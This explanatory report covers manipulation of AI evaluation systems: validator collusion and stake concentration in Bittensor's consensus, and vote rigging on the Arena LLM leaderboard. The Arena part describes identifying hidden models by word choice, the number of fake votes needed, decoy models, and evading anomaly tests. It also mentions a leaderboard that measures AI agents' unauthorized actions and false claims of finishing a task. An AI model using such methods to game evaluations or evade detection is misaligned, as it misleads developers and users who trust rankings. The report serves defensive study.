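Suppose agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, and half of all answers are good. If two honest validators each judge 90% of answers correctly and make independent errors, they agree 82% of the time when judging the same answer. When they judge different answers, they agree 50% of the time by chance. Their average payment is the difference, 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32. If both approve everything without looking, they always agree in both comparisons, so they earn 1 − 1 = 0.

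But if validators secretly share a list of random verdicts, their verdicts always match when they judge the same answer and match half the time when they judge different ones. They then earn 0.5, more than they would through honest work. A validator that copies another's reports also earns 0.5 when the payment compares the two. Peer prediction therefore needs a way to keep reports secret, and even then it doesn't stop validators from coordinating outside the system. Opentensor described the method but did not simulate it.

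Opentensor also suggests mixing in occasional test questions with known answers. If one question in 100 is a test, the penalty for failing has to be about 100 times what a validator gains by cheating on one question. This could deter colluders too, if someone trustworthy prepares the tests and validators can't recognize them. Opentensor left this for later work.

### Who holds the stake?

Yuma Consensus needs an honest majority of stake, and a few large holders could break it. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, measured how widely stake was spread. They collected 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025.

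In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority of the stake. Stake tended to be less concentrated in larger and older subnets, although a few holders still dominated some subnets with more than 10,000 wallets.

These figures include the wallets of scored participants, who don't score anyone and so don't need stake to vote. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66% of the stake in the median subnet. Lui and Sun also calculated the sum of the squared stake shares, a standard measure of concentration. Its median among validators was 0.06, about the same as for 17 validators with equal stakes, nine of which could together control the scores.

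Because the figures count wallets rather than people, they can understate or overstate how concentrated voting power is. One person may own many wallets, so the real concentration could be higher. A large validator may also vote with tokens that thousands of people have delegated to it. It controls those votes only until the delegators move their tokens elsewhere, which they can do if they notice dishonest scores.

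Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, so they have a possible commercial interest in Bittensor's weaknesses. They also found that validators' rewards followed stake closely, with a correlation of 0.80–0.95 in most subnets, as they should in a system that pays by stake. The correlation between rewards and performance, which they measured by a validator's agreement with the consensus, was only about 0.5. They propose rewarding this agreement more, partly to discourage copying, but this would probably encourage it, since copiers are especially good at agreeing with the consensus.

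Their data end on February 12, 2025, the day before a major redesign gave each subnet its own token. Newer figures are less detailed. Gaspar, in *State of Bittensor*, reports that by May 2026 the network had 128 subnets, and that in many of them the top 20 to 50 holders owned most of the tokens. Gaspar's firm, FalconX, trades in cryptocurrency, and he owns the company that supplied some of the data, so he stands to gain from interest in Bittensor. His figures count holders instead of a percentage of wallets and don't show who votes with the tokens. They can't show whether concentration has risen or fallen since the redesign, but ownership remains narrow in many subnets.

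Honest scores may also matter less to participants than the design suggests. In April 2026, according to Gaspar, 67 of the 128 subnets were destroying at least 99% of the tokens meant for scored participants, so even fair scores would have earned participants there almost nothing. The network's payment rules encouraged subnets to destroy tokens, because participants who sell their rewards reduce a subnet's future income.

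### Why a cap on stake can backfire

Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, so that each wallet in the top 12% would count as having no more than the wallet just below that group. When they applied this cap to past data, the median share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1–2% to about 20%.

They did not test what happens if large holders get around the cap by splitting their tokens among several wallets. Suppose that 88 wallets hold 10 tokens each and 12 wallets hold 1,000 each:

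- Without a cap, seven of the 12 large holders have to collude to control the vote.
- With a cap of 10 tokens, every wallet has the same weight, so a majority requires 51 of the 100 wallets.
- One large holder now divides its 1,000 tokens among 100 wallets. The cap remains at 10, and the holder has a weight of 1,000 against 990 for everyone else.

A single party with less than 8% of the tokens has gained a majority, at least until other large holders split their tokens too.

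Lui and Sun's two milder proposals also reward splitting, because they count large stakes at a declining rate, for instance by taking their logarithm. Registration fees or a limited number of validator places would make splitting more expensive.

### Who can change the rules?

All these protections are part of Bittensor's software, and a small group can replace the software without winning a vote. In April 2026, Covenant AI, which ran Templar and two other subnets, publicly announced that it was leaving, saying that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves had too much control. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, called the network's governance "decentralization theatre". Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

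Dare accused Steeves of suspending payments to Covenant's subnets, removing the team's power to moderate its own channels, shutting down its infrastructure and selling tokens to put pressure on the company. The next day, Steeves denied being able to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). He said he had sold some of his tokens in Covenant's subnets because they weren't running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily preventing Dare from deleting posts, which he described as honest criticism, but said he had later restored that ability. He said he didn't know what the accusation about infrastructure meant.

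The two accounts of the payments are partly compatible. Since November 2025, a subnet's income has depended on how much TAO investors move into and out of it, averaged over about 87 days. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its tokens, even without special powers. Covenant, itself a large holder, sold all its subnet tokens when it left, and their prices fell by as much as 40%. Gaspar writes that Steeves dispelled many of the allegations, but the published exchange is largely one man's word against another's.

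According to The Block, Steeves did not answer Dare's claim that he effectively controls the three-person group in charge of upgrades. Bittensor's *Governance* documentation confirms that such a group exists, but doesn't show that Steeves controls it. It states that upgrades and other privileged changes go through three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that stakeholders have no on-chain vote. In late 2024, such changes still needed majority approval from a senate of leading validators, but the developers have since removed that vote.

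Neither side accused the other of falsifying scores. But the keyholders could change the consensus formula no matter how stake was distributed.

Bittensor's *Governance Plan* describes a replacement that was not yet running on the main network in August 2026. Two of the three keyholders would have to approve a change. Up to 32 others, drawn from the largest stakers and the owners of leading subnets, would then have one to two days to block it. If fewer than 51% objected, the change would take effect automatically. Half of the 32 seats would go to the largest stakers, so concentrated stake would matter here too.

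In February 2026, Steeves was aiming for fully decentralized governance by the end of the year. By June, according to Value the Markets' *Understanding Bittensor's Path to Full Decentralization*, his target had moved to December 2027.

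## How many fake votes does it take to distort a public leaderboard?

Bittensor weights validators' scores by stake, but crowd leaderboards let anyone vote without putting up any money. In simulations based on past votes from the best-known leaderboard, several hundred fake votes were enough to change which model ranked first. An attacker would have had to go through tens of thousands of comparisons to cast them.

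The Arena leaderboard began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later called LMArena. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a good position can affect publicity, funding and revenue, so developers have a motive to cheat.

### From votes to ratings

Each comparison, or battle, sets two unnamed models against each other. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which resembles the Elo system in chess. If models A and B have ratings r_A and r_B, the chance that A wins is

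P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A 100-point lead gives the higher-rated model a 64% chance, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance. The site computes the ratings that best fit all the votes. With these ratings, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win.

Suppose a model has 500 wins and 500 losses against opponents rated 1,000, so its own rating is also 1,000. An attacker adds 100 fake wins against the same opponents. The model has now won 600 of 1,100 battles, and if the opponents' ratings stay the same, its rating rises by

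400 · log₁₀(600/500) ≈ 32 points

If the model had started with 5,000 wins and 5,000 losses, the same 100 votes would add only 3.4 points, and a 32-point gain would take 1,000. New models are therefore the easiest to push up. Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes under its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, although it typically waits for more.

### Recognizing a hidden model

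Arena's ranking counts only votes cast while the models' names are hidden, so an attacker has to recognize the models from their answers. Asking a model who it is doesn't help, because Arena discards votes from conversations that reveal a name.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that models can also be identified by their word choice. They collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same questions and trained a simple classifier on how often each word appeared. For most models, the classifier could distinguish the model from the others more than 95% of the time when the questions were well chosen. Developers can recognize their own models even more easily, for example by logging every answer they give.

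In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar classifier on answers from the real site. It correctly identified 328 of 360 answers from three models. Both groups added simulated votes to a copy of about 1.7 million real ones and recalculated the ranking, without casting fake votes on the live site.

### Votes and battles for each place

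In the simulations by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, the attacker voted only when the classifier reported the target model, and skipped all other battles.

| Change in the target's position | Fake votes | Battles the attacker has to enter |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The number of battles is so much higher because the site picks the models at random. With 129 models, each appears in about 1.6% of battles.

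The vote counts seem to leave out votes caused by the classifier's mistakes. The simulation assumed a false alarm rate of 5%, which would produce at least 1,700 mistaken votes in 35,000 battles, three times the 557 useful ones. The mistaken votes would be spread over many other models and have little effect on the ranking, but they would make the attacker easier to notice.

### Battles without the target

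An attacker can also use the other 98% of battles. Suppose the attacker wants to promote model A, which is just behind model B. A fake vote for model C over B lowers B's rating, which helps A even though A didn't take part. The vote also raises C's rating, so A's earlier wins against C count for more.

Min and colleagues simulated 20,000 fake votes, a little over 1% of the total. The target model rose by about four places on average when the attacker voted only in battles that included it, and by about ten when the attacker voted in every battle. It gained five or six places even when it never appeared in a battle. The targets started at around 92nd place on average, so these results are limited evidence about the top of the leaderboard. Min and colleagues state in their abstract that hundreds of votes are enough to improve a ranking, but their main tests used 20,000.

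Fleisig and colleagues found similar effects in a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 fake votes, and some gained up to 20 places with 10,000. They assumed that the attacker recognizes the models correctly. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Two thousand votes is about 2% of their dataset, and 2% of the more than 5 million votes on Arena's main text leaderboard would be about 100,000.

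### Manipulation without fake votes

An attacker can also vote honestly but choose questions that suit the target. In tests by Fleisig and colleagues, one model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the attacker wrote only in Hungarian. They simulated this by copying past battles and included languages with as few as 20, so some of the gains may come from repeating chance wins. Choosing questions by traits such as creativity or mathematics instead of language gave gains of up to 14 places. A check for dishonest votes can't catch this attack. The site could instead group similar questions and give each group equal weight.

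Developers can also enter extra models. If A beats a weak model C more reliably than B does, adding copies of C improves A's position relative to B. Adding ten copies raised some models by up to 15 places, and combining this with chosen questions increased the gain to as much as 45 places. Political parties have used the same tactic in Kiribati, where some elections use the Borda count, a points system mathematically close to Arena's ranking. Nauru's version, which gives much less credit for lower places, seems harder to manipulate. Adapting Nauru's rule cut the largest gain from extra models from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81.

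### How few honest votes decide first place

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest real votes they could remove to change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two swapped two versions of GPT-4 at the top. In both of the removed votes, one of these versions had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

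Such upsets have a larger effect because a vote changes ratings more when its result is more surprising. A model that loses to an equally rated opponent falls 0.5 wins short of its expected score, while one that loses to a model rated 400 points lower falls 0.91 wins short.

Other leaderboards were less fragile. Changing the leader took 18 of 10,501 votes in web design and 61 of 24,469 in search. On MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, it took 92 of 3,355. But MT-bench compared only six models, so wider gaps between them may explain part of the difference.

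This result shows that the top two models were practically tied, so the difference between first and second place means little. Two fake votes would not necessarily decide first place on the live site, because the researchers could pick the two most influential votes after the fact, whereas an attacker has to take whatever battles come up.

### Raising the cost of an attack

Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack with N actions as

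cost = ⌈N/m⌉ · c_account + N · c_action + c_detector

Here m is the number of actions the site allows per account, and the three c terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. An action is a vote or a battle, depending on which the site limits. Without defenses, one account is enough and actions are nearly free, so the attack costs about $440, the price of collecting answers to train the classifier.

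Logins and rate limits force the attacker to obtain many accounts. If the site allows 100 battles per account, moving a model from second to first place takes 450 accounts. At $1 each, they add only $450 to the cost of the attack, so the protection depends on how hard accounts are to get. A phone number costs more than an email address, and a personhood check would cost more still, but each extra requirement also drives away honest voters.

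**Bot detection** makes each action more expensive for the attacker. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every vote adds a solving service's fee to each one, but AI models can now solve many of these puzzles without such a service.

**Rejecting repeated questions** is a much stronger defense if the attacker has to train a new classifier for every question. At about $2.20 each, classifiers for 45,000 battles cost $99,000. An attacker who accepts more mistakes can avoid most of this cost, because the classifier that Min and colleagues built also worked on questions it hadn't seen in training, with 79% accuracy among 25 models.

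**Anomaly tests** look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. The site calculates how likely an account's votes would be if they came from an honest user, and flags the account if fewer than 1% of simulated honest users look as unusual. This catches attackers who vote at random in battles without the target model, but not those who follow the public ranking in those battles, because their votes look normal.

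To expose these attackers, the site could publish slightly false ratings and look for accounts whose votes follow them. Making the ratings less accurate makes attackers easier to detect but the leaderboard less reliable. The test also needs many votes from each account, and users in the dataset of 1.7 million votes cast only 3.5 each on average. An attacker with enough accounts can keep each one below the number of votes the test needs.

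Min and colleagues found that an attacker could also evade the test more often by casting about 20% of its votes normally. The detection rate fell to 20%, while the target kept more than 85% of its gain. As a defense, they tried discarding every vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the target still rose by six or seven places. Such a filter would also discard honest upsets, making strong models look unbeatable and holding back improved newcomers.

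Both groups warned the site's operators in August and September 2024. The operators then worked with Huang, Nasr and colleagues on the study and its defenses. By January 2025, the site had bot protection, rate limits and a test for malicious users, and was adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. The operators said they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. This is weak reassurance because an attacker who imitates honest voters would probably go unnoticed. LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, also said in its policy that it had published its method for identifying anomalous users. Attackers could therefore test their votes against it in advance.

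### Limiting each voter's influence

A leaderboard can also limit each voter's influence, whether or not the voter looks suspicious. The simplest way is to cap the total weight of each account's votes. With a cap of five votes, the account that added 100 fake wins in the first example would raise the model's rating by 1.7 points instead of 32. The attacker would need 20 accounts to gain the full 32 points.

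A median of voters' scores seems to offer similar protection, but it can be unstable. If ten voters give a model 0 points and ten give it 100, one more vote decides whether the median is 0 or 100. A regularized median avoids this by pulling the result toward a default score, here 0. If voters give the scores x₁ to xₙ, the result is

the z that minimizes z²/(2L) + |z − x₁| + … + |z − xₙ|

The first term grows as z moves away from 0 and keeps one additional voter from shifting the result by more than L. With L = 0.1, an attacker needs at least 320 accounts to move a score by 32 points, however extreme their votes are. Tournesol, a platform where volunteers compare YouTube videos, uses this type of rule.

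The drawback is that honest voters have just as little influence. Twenty of them can move a new model by at most two points, so a good one rises slowly. The rule also requires every voter to score every model, which a visitor who votes three or four times can't do.

### Arena in late 2026

Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). Arena sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks, so it depends on their business as well as on public trust.

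The main rankings still use Bradley-Terry ratings, and Arena invites users to vote as often as they like. Neither its FAQ nor its current policy describes defenses against fake votes or states whether voters need an account. The earlier defenses may still be in place, but outsiders can't judge how well they work. Anyone can inspect the open-source ranking software and the part of the voting data that Arena releases.

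An earlier version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions showing new and leading models more often. This gives a new model a reliable rating sooner, but it also lets an attacker find the model in fewer battles.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 the rankings began to include votes from ordinary chats that the site turns into battles. This adds honest votes, which dilute fake ones. Arena also found that voters in these battles favored the answer on the left, and now corrects for it. The correction works because the bias is the same across many voters, unlike an attack designed to blend in.

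Two newer leaderboards rely less on votes. Agent Arena, launched in June, uses signals such as file downloads and retries while a model carries out a task. The Alignment Index, added in October, measures failures such as unauthorized actions and false claims that a task is finished. Faking a whole work session takes more effort than voting for an answer, but an attacker could still do it, because both leaderboards draw their signals from users' sessions.

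Arena keeps adding vote-based leaderboards. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* lists one for 3D games and simulations that opened on November 24. A specialized leaderboard like this starts with far fewer votes than the main text ranking has, so each fake vote has more effect.
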